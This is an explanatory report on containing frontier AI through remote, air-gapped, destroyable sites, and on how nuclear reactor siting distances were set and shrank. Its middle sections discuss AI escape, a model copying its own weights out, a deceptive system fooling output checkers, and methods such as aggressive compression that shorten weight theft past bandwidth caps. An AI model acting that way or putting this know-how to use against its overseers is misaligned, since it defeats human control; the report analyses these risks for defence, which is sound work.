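# Physical isolation and remote siting as a way to contain frontier AI

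## What isolating a frontier AI system means, and who has proposed it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models in large data centres and sell access to them over the internet. Some people worry about what such a model might do or who might steal it. They want developers to train or run the most powerful models only at remote, closed sites that an operator or a government could destroy in an emergency. The idea borrows from the way governments have at various times kept nuclear reactors, explosives stores and laboratories for dangerous germs away from the people they could hurt. An AI model is a stranger thing to isolate than any of these, starting with the equipment involved.

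### What the site would hold

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips, which need cables and switches to move data among them, a large and steady supply of electricity, and cooling. Harris and Harris (2025) estimate in *America's Superintelligence Project* that one Nvidia H100, an AI chip now some generations old, draws about 1,340 watts including its share of the server, plus up to 30 per cent for cooling and other overheads. With the full 30 per cent, a site drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run about 570,000 H100s and would be hard to hide or move quickly.

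The most valuable thing inside, the trained model, is far smaller. It consists of weights, a file of numbers that set the strength of the connections within the model. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. The file fits on portable drives, and copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice a theft, whereas stolen plutonium would be missing from its vault. Destroying the building would not destroy a copy that had already been taken elsewhere.

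During training, chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, usually for weeks or months, and adjust the model's weights as they go. Deployment means running the finished model, for customers or inside the company. Training can in principle take place at an isolated site, with the data carried in beforehand, but selling the model to the public requires some connection to the public. Use inside the company falls between the two, because a developer may set an unreleased model to work on the company's own research, with no customers involved but many tools available to the model. A plan that covers only training would not address this internal use, and Harris and Harris warn that an uncontrolled system could be dangerous at this stage too, particularly if it can reach the internet.

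An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside. The isolated system can be large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the strictest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for AI developers, describes an air-gapped network that may span several facilities joined by encrypted links, including, for example, an office in San Francisco. The model weights sit in inner enclaves, each within one building. Any transfer out of an enclave above a set bandwidth has to travel on encrypted physical media, so people and drives still cross the gap.

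### Four measures under one word

"Isolation" covers four separate measures. An operator can put distance between the site and the people around it, separate its computers from outside networks, restrict who may enter, or prepare the site so that someone can quickly and permanently disable it. Advocates tend to group these measures together, and using one word for them makes them look like a single property that a site either has or lacks.

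A site can have any one of these features without the others. A data centre in open farmland that serves a chatbot over fibre-optic cable is remote, but its distance does nothing to keep a model in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a network that has no outside connection but includes an office in the middle of a city. Ordinary commercial data centres restrict entry to some extent while staying connected to outside networks. Harris and Harris, who toured one in November 2024 with former special forces operators, report that visitors often find it hard to photograph the computer halls, though other kinds of intrusion would be easy. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes controls for a dangerous AI that include cutting its network cables electromechanically or flooding the data centre, and an operator could install both at a site in a city.

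The distinction matters because people can easily present one measure as though it provided the protection of another. Barbed wire does not stop data from leaving through a cable, and a missile aimed at the building would still endanger the neighbours if the cable were cut.

### From the box to the building

The idea began with confining software, which does not depend on where the computer is. Writers on AI risk discussed an "AI box", a sealed computing environment for a system too intelligent to trust. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to confine a machine more intelligent than people so that nothing leaks out. A perfect seal would make the system useless, since people must at least observe it to get any use from it, but what they observe can influence them, perhaps enough that they open the box. Yampolskiy claimed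 only that his own protocol might delay the harm. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) treated the box as a place to test systems before use and listed ways a test could go wrong, including the system tampering with the test, copying itself onto the internet or talking its operators into something dangerous. Turchin (2021) borrowed the layered defences of nuclear power plants, but conceded that confinement was a low-quality solution to be used on top of others.

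Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, described a "thought experiment" called the Island in an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Experts trying to build "God-like AI", a system beyond human understanding or control, would do so only inside a highly secure, air-gapped facility. The law would forbid all other attempts, and nothing could be sold "off-island" until it was provably safe. Work on narrow, useful AI would continue outside the facility under rules similar to those for new medicines.

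Hogarth's Island could be anywhere, since he asks for network separation, very strong security and a legal monopoly but specifies no location or distance. His precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which he cites for taking the profit motive out of research. CERN is a poor model for seclusion because it sits on the edge of Geneva and publishes its results. The exit rule is a harder problem. Hogarth also calls alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that match human ones, essentially unsolved, and says that nobody can demonstrate in advance what a large model will do. If he is right, nothing will leave the Island for a long time, and the plan depends on governments tolerating that.

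Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution based on a similar idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and have cloud companies enforce the limit, backed by controls on the supply of AI chips. The consortium would use hardware cut off from the internet, biometric locks, patrols, background checks and monitoring of its scientists' private lives. The authors want to prevent theft and what they call "breakout", and they want staff to be able to abort a training run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities.

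The proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues comes closer to physical remoteness than any other early proposal. It lists "physical isolation of the facility" among its measures for controlling access, but specifies no distance. It also calls for a location that is "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure", which has more to do with reassuring rival governments than with protecting a nearby town. Hausenloy and colleagues partly retreat from isolation by adding that researchers would not have to move to a single site, because the work can be done remotely. They write that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might serve instead, with some loss of security. That loss could be large, because a scientist who works on the model from another city needs a connection to the system, and each connection has to be defended.

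Hogarth and the MAGIC paper both pair the sealed site with a ban on everyone else, for a reason that later plans often omit. Hausenloy and colleagues explain that an internet connection makes an AI system more capable and more attractive to buyers, so in open competition a connected laboratory beats a sealed one. They don't address whether governments would agree to such a ban.

### Soldiers and spies

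In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a May 2024 interview with Nathan Gardels in the magazine Noema, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said he suspected that the United States and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers capable of inventing things on their own. They would be kept on an army base with a nuclear power source, "surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns". He reasoned that their abilities would exceed what a government wants to give its competitors, or its own citizens without permission. His concern was therefore who could get in and what they could take out. He did not say whether the base would be remote.

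Schmidt seemed to approve of part of this forecast, adding that it made sense to have a few such machines. In March 2025, however, he, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argued that the United States should not pursue human-level AI through a government-backed effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, because the race could end in conflict between the great powers (Fortune, 2025). If the two countries reach agreements about AI, as Schmidt hoped in the interview, each would want to inspect the other's machines, and keeping them on army bases would make that harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites because a host government will hesitate to admit inspectors who might learn other secrets there.

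The one prominent proposal that asks for remoteness is *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI. After a year of work and more than 100 interviews, they concluded that a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability at all tasks, would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start, since existing ones probably cannot be retrofitted to the necessary standard. The main threat they see is the Chinese state, which they expect to steal the weights or sabotage the site, so much of what they want is a site that is harder to destroy. They estimate that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility, though a special forces operator they consulted put the cost below $20,000. The facility's head of security thought repairs would take at least six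 months.

Gladstone recommends distance as a protection against eavesdropping. Laser microphones and similar devices can pick up conversations, and a dense city gives spies both noise and cover. Gladstone therefore proposes building new facilities on undeveloped land "far from densely populated urban areas". This applies to research offices at least as much as to computer halls, because an expert can pass on a valuable technical secret in a few minutes of talk. The distance is meant to protect the project from the people around it, whereas a rule that keeps houses away from a reactor protects the residents, so citing Gladstone's proposal as support for protecting the public misreads it. The evidence is also hard to weigh, because the recommendation rests on unnamed former intelligence and special operations staff and much of the surrounding detail is blacked out. Gladstone gives no minimum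 distance, and it acknowledges that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco.

Harris and Harris treat the escape of the AI itself as a further problem. Before superintelligence is reached, containment might stop a model from copying its own weights out of the site, or catch it trying. But they think a true superintelligence with goals of its own probably could not be contained in the long run.

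Ilya Sutskever's proposed bunker was meant to shelter people, not contain an AI, though it is sometimes discussed alongside proposals for isolating AI. Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build the bunker before releasing human-level AI. Fortune (2025), drawing on the book *Empire of AI*, describes it as a doomsday shelter for the company's researchers.

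More recent proposals have mostly moved towards rules that would apply wherever a data centre is located. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require companies to tell the government how they protect their training runs and weights, both physically and against hackers, with stricter requirements as the models improve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) gives much more detail on how to engineer a closed network, and allows the office to be in a city. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drops the idea of a safe site. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training and prohibit research towards superintelligence, and the agreement's supporters would consider such research a violation even at a well-guarded site.

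Someone who now proposes a remote, closed and destroyable site is therefore combining parts from different plans, which their authors designed against different dangers. The distance comes from Gladstone's worry about spies, the monopoly from Hogarth and MAGIC, the flooding from Mickens and colleagues. The combination may still be a good one, but it needs its own defence, and a judge of it can put these questions to the proposer:

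1. Which danger should the isolation stop? Theft of the weights, an AI system that gets out through a network, and an attack on the building call for different measures.
2. How far from other people should the site stand, and whom does the distance protect? Reactors, explosives stores, chemical plants and pathogen laboratories have all had to settle this.
3. How will the operator cut the site off from networks, and what still has to cross the gap for the work to go on?
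4. Whom will the operator admit, and who checks the equipment and supplies that come in with them?
5. Can anyone destroy the site in time, on whose order, and what if a copy of the weights is already elsewhere?
6. Who will keep paying for the isolation, year after year, when connecting the model would earn money?

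## Which AI dangers distance can reduce

A safety distance protects people only if the harm weakens as it travels. Anyone judging a proposal for a remote AI site therefore needs to know what kinds of harm could spread from it. Blast, poisonous gas and germs all weaken with distance, though in different ways, but a copied file is the same however far it is sent.

### How harm weakens on the way

An explosion is the simplest case. Its energy spreads through a growing volume of air, so the pressure drops steeply near the source and more gently further out. The pattern is regular enough that the rules for explosives stores use a formula to calculate the separation distance from the weight of explosive.

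Distance protects less predictably against gas or radioactive dust. Wind carries the material in one direction and turbulence mixes it with clean air, so someone ten kilometres downwind usually breathes a much smaller dose than someone at the fence, and someone upwind may breathe none. Most of the material remains in the air or on the ground, which matters if even a low dose does harm, but it does not multiply as it spreads.

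An infection can reproduce, so distance weakens it only until it finds a new host. A virus that drifts out of an isolated laboratory may well die in the surrounding fields, but a technician who breathes it in can carry it home to the town undiminished. After that, kilometres are a poor guide to who is in danger. The physicists Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing measured the "effective distance" between countries along the shortest path through the air-travel network, counting busy routes as short ones. Their measure predicts well when an epidemic will reach a country, according to *Hyperbolic Mapping of Human Proximity Networks* (2020). *Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes how an outbreak that looks disorderly on an ordinary map becomes a regular wave when effective distance replaces kilometres. By that measure, a desert laboratory whose staff fly home at weekends is close to many people.

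Copied information does not even need a host to restore its strength. The thousandth copy of a file matches the first.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose that a frontier model's weights fill 2 terabytes, which is a realistic size. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. NVIDIA's compressed version of it is a download of about 1.6 terabytes (NVIDIA, 2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places Kimi K3 very near the frontier at its release. Moonshot offers the model openly, so nobody needs to steal it, but its size is a fair guide to the size of models that other companies keep secret.

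A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link would move it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, while a 1-megabit-per-second link would need 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Moving the site 1,000 kilometres further away would add only about 5 milliseconds to the whole transfer, because light travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre and the delay occurs only once. Bandwidth therefore determines whether a model can copy itself out, or a hacker can copy it, in a useful time, and distance has almost no effect.

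Anthropic already limits the data that can leave its systems, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a physical cap on bandwidth at the edge of each enclave that holds model weights, meant to work even if every other defence fails. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by any method. That holds only if the operator also counts the drives that people carry out. The cap must also be tight, because a limit that made copying the weights take ten hours would clearly not protect them, though it might deter rivals from splitting a training run between groups of chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out.

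The 185 days may be optimistic, because a thief can shrink the file first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired the damage with further training, after which it had lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. A company could not run a service this way, but a thief can do the extra training. They report making files 16 to 100 times smaller than at 16 bits per parameter. NVIDIA's version of Kimi K3 already uses fewer than five bits, so the tested method would make a file like that about four times smaller and reduce 185 days to about 46. The top of their range would reduce it to about a week. However, the model they tested was nearly 2,000 times smaller than Kimi K3, and their evidence that large models compress even better is preliminary.

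A longer theft gives the operator more chances to notice it. In a simple model that Brown and colleagues use, the operator has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, so the thief stays hidden for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent (a figure chosen only for illustration), a thief who needs 185 days succeeds about 16 per cent of the time, and one who needs 46 days about 63 per cent. An operator who relies on a cap should therefore set it for the smallest file that a thief could use, and should also monitor for theft.

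Caps of this kind do not protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a screen. The caps also do not stop an AI system from acting on outside computers without copying itself to them, because a 1-megabit link carries a few kilobytes of commands in a fraction of a second.

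### Six dangers and four measures

The table compares the four measures that "isolation" can mean against six dangers. Each cell describes the case where the measure works as designed and the operator relies on it alone.

| Danger | Distance | Network separation | Restricted access | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Makes strangers easier to spot; does nothing against hackers | Blocks theft over a network; leaves drives and people | Main defence against insiders and intruders | Too late once a copy has left; could keep weights from an invading army |
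| Escape of the AI | Almost nothing | Main defence | Reduces the number of people whom the AI could persuade to help | Works only while every copy is on the site |
| Harmful advice that people carry out | Nothing | Cuts off the public, but not staff or recipients of approved outputs | Limits who can ask | Ends new advice; cannot recall old advice |
| Misuse by the owner | Nothing, and it may hide the misuse | Little, since the owner controls the connection | Little, and it may remove witnesses | Helps only if someone else can order it |
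| Attack by a rival state | Spares bystanders; does not shield the site | Hinders hacking, but not missiles | Hinders sabotage by insiders | Denies the attacker the weights, at the price of the site |
| Physical accident | Protects neighbours from fire and smoke | Nothing | Puts fewer people at risk inside | Little, and the means of destruction add a hazard |

Distance helps most with the dangers in the bottom two rows, where the harm comes from the building. A data centre can have large batteries and tanks of diesel for backup power, and a fire in either is a serious industrial accident. The data centre therefore needs the kind of separation a factory does, which is much less than a desert site provides. If the site had its own nuclear reactor, as in Eric Schmidt's forecast, the reactor would need a safety distance whether or not it powered an AI.

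Harmful advice is the hardest danger for any kind of siting to reduce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper in which Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argued against a Manhattan Project for AI, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with limited expertise that made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The paper warns that an AI system could guide a similar group step by step through designing a germ, finding the ingredients and spreading it. The deaths would occur wherever the group was, and a germ, unlike sarin, could go on spreading. Twenty pages of instructions come to perhaps 60 kilobytes, so the bandwidth cap that would delay the weights by 185 days would delay the instructions by only half a second.

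Isolation may make misuse by the owner worse. The same paper warns that a state might use superintelligence to gain a "strategic monopoly", a lasting dominance over its rivals. A sealed site would keep out the customers, journalists and foreign inspectors who might notice such a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two authorised people for critical operations on a protected model. This is a sound rule against a rogue employee, but it offers little protection against an employer who chooses both people. Protecting against the owner requires someone outside the organisation with the power to inspect the site or stop the work, which a remote location does not provide.

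The destruction column depends on where the copies are. In March 2026, during Iranian strikes on the Gulf, drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In September the company said that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers of the Emirates sites had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data that they could still reach. In Bahrain, Amazon gave up on recovering anything that customers had not moved out in time. These commercial cloud sites were built to keep customers running through failures, so they show how readily data can survive the loss of a building when its owner wants to preserve it.

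To contain a model, an operator has to know where every copy is. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected the practice to fade. An escaped or stolen copy also wouldn't need a site like the one it left. NVIDIA tested its version of Kimi K3 on eight chips, and the model was ready to run about 18 minutes after starting up. Eight chips fit in a single server, which a thief could house almost anywhere.

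### What distance does contribute

A site surrounded by empty land still has some advantages. It gets few casual visitors, and it denies spies the cover that worried Harris and Harris about cities. Guards have reason to check any unknown car on a remote private road. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends layers of fences and controlled areas, so that guards can detect an intruder before the intruder reaches the protected rooms, and asks planners to consider those layers when they choose a site. Open land leaves room for these layers, but a remote site is also further from the police. The standard allows as little as five minutes for a response to some alarms, so a remote site needs enough armed guards of its own.

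A remote site may also have fewer connections to cut. An operator who builds on bare ground can lay one cable, record its route and install a switch to disconnect it, whereas an old city building may have lines in its walls from several telecoms companies. This advantage comes from building afresh as much as from distance. The operator also has to keep anyone from adding other connections later, including satellite links, which work at remote sites too.

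The best argument for distance is that fewer people would be harmed if someone attacked the site. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centres in remote places for this reason. It calls the principle "city avoidance" and takes it from the cold war, when the superpowers placed missile silos far from large populations. The paper argues more broadly that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner a decisive lead, and that the prospect of sabotage deters everyone from racing. If states resorted to missiles, remote siting would keep the strikes away from cities.

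Attackers may also have motives that have little to do with superintelligence. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, links the threat against data centres to Iran's strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. An attacker with that aim has reason to hit an expensive data centre whatever model it runs.

Building AI sites away from cities could make an attack on them more likely, because a government may find it easier to order a strike that would kill few civilians. Suppose a strike would kill 1,000 bystanders at a city site and 10 at a desert site (both figures are invented). A strike on the desert site would have to be more than 100 times as likely before that site was the worse choice for bystanders. That seems improbable, so the desert site is probably still safer for them. But this calculation leaves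 out the risk that a strike starts a war and the danger to people who work at the site.

Distance does not hide a data centre from a rival state or protect it from attack. Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks expect satellites to spot an American "desert compound" easily, and they write that no above-ground data centre can currently be defended from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as normal construction. They also think missiles would probably be unnecessary, since a rival could extort an insider into tampering with the model or hack the cooling system, and distance prevents neither. Even perfect containment would not reassure the rival, because in their account a state has reason to fear an opponent's AI project whether the opponent loses control of the system or keeps control of a powerful one.

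### What a useful system has to send out

Critics of isolation object that a system can't help the world without sending something out, such as medicine designs or answers to questions. Some of those answers could be dangerous. Yampolskiy's perfect seal is the extreme case, since it lets nothing out and so makes the system useless. Defenders reply that a few checked outputs are safer than open access. The strength of that reply depends on which danger the checks are meant to prevent.

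Isolation behind a slow link protects very well against theft of the weights. A 1-megabit-per-second link can carry roughly 20,000 English words every second, so an operator could sell a great deal of text through it, while a thief would need months to copy the model. The outputs also have some value to a thief, because a competitor can train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists outputs among the things to protect for that reason, but Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the original.

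Escape and harmful advice are harder to prevent, since a short message may be enough for either. One approach is to make the messages even shorter. Rinberg and colleagues had a small Anthropic model, Haiku, attempt problems in mathematics, science and programming, ask the much stronger Opus ten yes-or-no questions, and then revise its answer. They suggest that the most capable model could be strictly limited to sending out such yes-or-no answers, while a weaker model outside the limit writes the full text for the user. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 different messages, which leaves very little room for a hidden program or a persuasive speech.

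Such narrow channels also leave little room for help. With Opus answering its questions, Haiku recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved on the easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. Much of that came from Haiku reconsidering the problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, it recovered 7.9 per cent with Opus and 6.5 per cent in a control experiment where it answered its own questions. The 72 per cent came from a set of 12 problems, on which Haiku alone recovered 67 per cent. Results improved on some tests when Opus also chose the questions, so better questions may make the method more useful. Some knowledge will not fit through such a narrow channel whatever the questions, such as the first five decimal places of the square root of 17, which a small model has no way to work out.

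Longer outputs need a checker, and checking for mistakes differs from checking for harm. A small, trusted program can confirm that a formal mathematical proof is correct, but not whether the proof would help someone break the encryption on bank transfers. Human experts would have to judge a drug design for both, probably with laboratory tests, and a deceptive system could search for a design that passed the tests but did something else in the body. Some people who favour confinement think a system could be clever enough to do valuable work but not to fool its checkers. That may be possible, but an operator would need some way of knowing when the system had become able to fool them.

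Public access may also matter less to developers in future. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* predicts that the value of frontier models will come increasingly from their use in internal research, including research on AI, more than from serving customers. Developers would then lose less by running a closed site. The site would also send out fewer chatbot replies and more designs for new AI systems, which are among the hardest outputs to check.

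## How nuclear reactors were sited, and why the distances shrank

In 1950 the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a panel that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), put a number on how far people should live from a reactor. Its report, WASH-3, gave a formula for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor where nobody would live:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A research reactor of 1,000 kilowatts needed about a third of a mile. A large modern power reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the formula gives a radius of 17.3 miles. A circle of that size covers about 940 square miles, three times the land area of New York City.

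This formula requires about a fifth of an acre for each kilowatt of reactor power. The government could set aside that much land in a desert where it already owned the land, but an electricity company could not afford to buy it. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of American nuclear regulation in the 1960s, describes the two reactors that Commonwealth Edison planned at Zion, Illinois. Each would produce a little over 3,000 megawatts of heat, and the two shared a 250-acre site. About 200,000 people lived within ten miles. Under the 1950 formula, just one of the reactors would have needed about 2,400 times as much land as the whole site.

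The committee had almost no accidents to learn from. Its chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, later explained that a mistake in making a car might kill ten people, while a mistake with a reactor could endanger a city, so "the trials had to be on paper". In his account of the method, quoted in Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, designers had to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment to prevent it, and the committee then tried to think of a worse one. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

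### A building in place of miles

The formula gave no credit for a structure that could hold in a release, but designers soon began adding such structures. When General Electric built a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany, it enclosed the reactor in a large steel shell. Argonne National Laboratory put a small research reactor near Chicago inside a gas-tight concrete building. The first commercial plant, at Shippingport near Pittsburgh, also had a containment building, as did nearly every American reactor that followed after 1957.

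A containment building delays the release of radioactive material. If a large pipe breaks, cooling water escapes as steam, and the fuel may overheat and give off radioactive gases. The building's strong, nearly airtight shell traps the steam and gases. Sprays can then cool them and wash out some of the iodine, other material settles on the walls, and the shortest-lived radioactivity dies away. Only a slow leak reaches the neighbours. Engineers can measure how fast the building leaks before the reactor runs, by pumping air into the empty building to the pressure an accident would produce and watching how fast the pressure falls.

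The nuclear industry uses the term "engineered safeguards" for equipment that holds or reduces a release and so takes the place of distance. Containment is the best-known example. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found it hard to decide how much distance such equipment could replace. In 1959 its regulatory staff drafted siting rules that leaned towards distance. Industry objected, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's panel. One draft listed distances for each level of reactor power, but the committee argued that nobody had yet reviewed the data critically enough to put such numbers in a formal regulation. The AEC moved its sample calculation out of the rule and into a separate technical document, TID-14844. The rule, 10 CFR Part 100, took effect in 1962.

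### How the 1962 rule computed a distance

Part 100 replaced the single radius with a procedure, which started from an accident and worked outwards.

1. Assume that the fuel melts. In the sample calculation all the radioactive noble gases, half the iodine and 1 per cent of the solids enter the containment building, and half of that iodine sticks to surfaces.
2. Assume that the building holds but leaks 0.1 per cent of its contents each day.
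3. Assume bad weather, with a light wind and stable air that carry the leak towards one person with little dilution.
4. Find how far away that person must be to receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland, which absorbs iodine. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem was five times the yearly average that the AEC allowed its workers.

The calculation gives two distances. The first is to the edge of the exclusion area, where a person's radiation dose must stay within the limits for the first two hours. The second is to the outer edge of the surrounding "low population zone", which has few enough residents to evacuate or otherwise protect. A person's dose there must stay within the same limits for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor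 as that outer edge.

At a leak rate of 0.1 per cent a day, only about one part in 12,000 of the airborne material escapes in the first two hours. For a reactor as powerful as the one Consolidated Edison wanted to build in New York, the sample calculation gave an exclusion radius of one mile and a low population zone reaching 16.5 miles. People could therefore live on most of the land that the 1950 formula would have emptied, provided that the authorities could evacuate them in time.

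Further equipment could shrink the distances again. As an illustration, if the dose falls with distance raised to the power 1.5 (a rough figure for dispersing gas), filters and sprays that cut the release to a tenth would cut the required distance to about a fifth, from 16.5 miles to 3.6. Part 100 explicitly allowed this kind of argument. Under its wording, applicants were "free—and indeed encouraged" to show why other considerations should count. The current rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, still offers the 1962 document as a starting point.

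The procedure depended on four assumptions, which Clifford Beck of the AEC had set out when the debate began. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of reactor safety, lists them: a major accident was unlikely, an upper limit on the release could be estimated, reactors would be built in inhabited areas, and the containment building would hold. The AEC's advisers realised a few years later that the last assumption was the weakest.

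### The reactor that New York did not get

Consolidated Edison tested the new rule before it took effect by announcing plans for a reactor in Queens. In December 1962 the company applied to build the Ravenswood plant on the East River, about a mile and a half from both Central Park and the United Nations. With 1,000 megawatts of electrical output, it would have been the largest power reactor in the world. Five million people lived or worked within five miles during the day. The company proposed an exclusion area of 675 by 550 feet, about eight and a half acres, whereas the sample calculation called for a circle a mile in radius.

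The company's main reason was the cost of transmission. In the city it had to bury many of its power lines, at about $3 million a mile, so a plant next to its customers would save a lot of money. It also wanted to avoid the smoke of another oil-fired plant and the strikes that interrupted coal deliveries. Time's *Atoms Downtown* pointed out that all eleven existing plants stood outside heavily populated areas, but that refusing this one would slow the industry that the AEC, its regulator, also had a duty to promote.

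The company proposed to rely on a concrete dome, about 150 feet across and seven feet thick, instead of distance. Two steel skins inside the dome would stand two feet apart, and pumps would return anything that leaked into the gap. Harland Forbes, the chairman, said his company could safely build such a plant "in Times Square for that matter". David Lilienthal, who had chaired the AEC in the late 1940s, told Congress that he would not dream of living in Queens if the plant went ahead. Residents packed a church hall in a snowstorm to oppose it, and the city council heard 59 witnesses in one day.

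The AEC's staff narrowed the question to whether the containment could make up for the lack of distance. They used a computer to model an accident in the company's design and found that doses outside would exceed the limits even if every safeguard worked as planned. A reactor in the middle of a city had to release essentially no radioactivity, and the staff wrote that the problem of guaranteeing this "appears overwhelming". Consolidated Edison withdrew its proposal in January 1964, saying it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. A member of the safeguards committee remarked that this did not fit the company's earlier argument about the cost of power lines.

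The company withdrew, so the AEC never had to rule, and other companies kept trying. Boston Edison wanted a site nine miles from the centre of Boston. In 1965 the regulatory staff asked the commissioners to keep reactors out of large cities until engineers had perhaps ten years' experience with the new safeguards. The commissioners refused, partly because they feared discouraging the industry. Either decision was also awkward because Congress was about to consider renewing the law under which the government covered nuclear accidents. A ban on city reactors would suggest that reactors were dangerous, while permission to build them would suggest that the industry no longer needed the cover.

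The staff then enforced a limit that nobody had formally adopted. They told Boston Edison that they would not approve its site, and the company moved the project to Plymouth, Massachusetts. After approving a second reactor at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, they agreed among themselves to oppose any large reactor with more people around it than Indian Point had. A New Jersey company that chose a site 17 miles from Philadelphia also had to find another site. Walker calls the outcome a compromise. It kept reactors out of city centres, but applicants learned of the limit only when the staff objected to their sites.

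Forbes had made the industry's best argument when he said that a plant was either safe to build or it was not, "whether it would be 500 people affected or 5,000,000". That would be right if engineers knew that the safeguards would work, but the staff replied that engineers did not know this. If the safeguards failed, the authorities could evacuate thousands of people but not millions, and a small release that would disperse harmlessly over farmland might hurt many people in a city. Distance was useful because it did not depend on the safeguards working.

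### When the containment might not hold

Doubts about the fourth assumption grew in the mid-1960s. As reactors became larger, members of the safeguards committee asked what would happen if the emergency cooling failed. Molten fuel might melt through the steel vessel and the floor beneath, and its heat could break open the containment building. Because a meltdown could itself cause the loss of containment, the building could no longer count as a separate line of defence.

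According to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, the AEC responded by shifting its attention from containing a meltdown to preventing one, and manufacturers added larger and duplicate cooling systems. The AEC did not move reactors further away. Emergency cooling had started partly as a way to justify a site, but now the distance calculation was valid only if the cooling worked.

A task force at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, tried to reverse the trend. Its August 1979 report, NUREG-0625, recommended a minimum exclusion distance and limits on nearby population regardless of the plant's design, so that better equipment would no longer let a company build closer to a city. The task force also wanted siting to take account of accidents worse than those the plant was designed to survive. The NRC didn't adopt the scheme. When it revised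 Part 100 in 1996, it kept the dose calculation and left population density figures to guidance. Under that guidance, applicants should consider other sites if the average density exceeds 500 people per square mile out to 20 miles.

The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, happened five months before the task force reported. About half the fuel in one reactor melted, but the containment held nearly all the radioactivity, and the average dose to people within ten miles was about 0.008 rem. Officials managed the public response much less well. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but more than 100,000 people left.

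The NRC responded by planning for evacuation. From 1980 it required two emergency zones around each large plant. Within about 10 miles, the authorities must be ready to shelter or move residents, and within about 50 miles they must be ready to control food and water. People may live and build in both zones, so they don't extend the exclusion area, and they become harder to evacuate as the population grows. Explosives stores and chemical plants have the same problem.

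### What Fukushima showed

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that ran the cooling equipment at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A single flood disabled several safeguards at once. Three reactors melted down, and their containments leaked. The government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to evacuate, then extended the order to 10 kilometres and, by the evening of the second day, to 20 kilometres (about 12 miles). It later told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. The US government advised its own citizens to leave the area within 50 miles of the plant.

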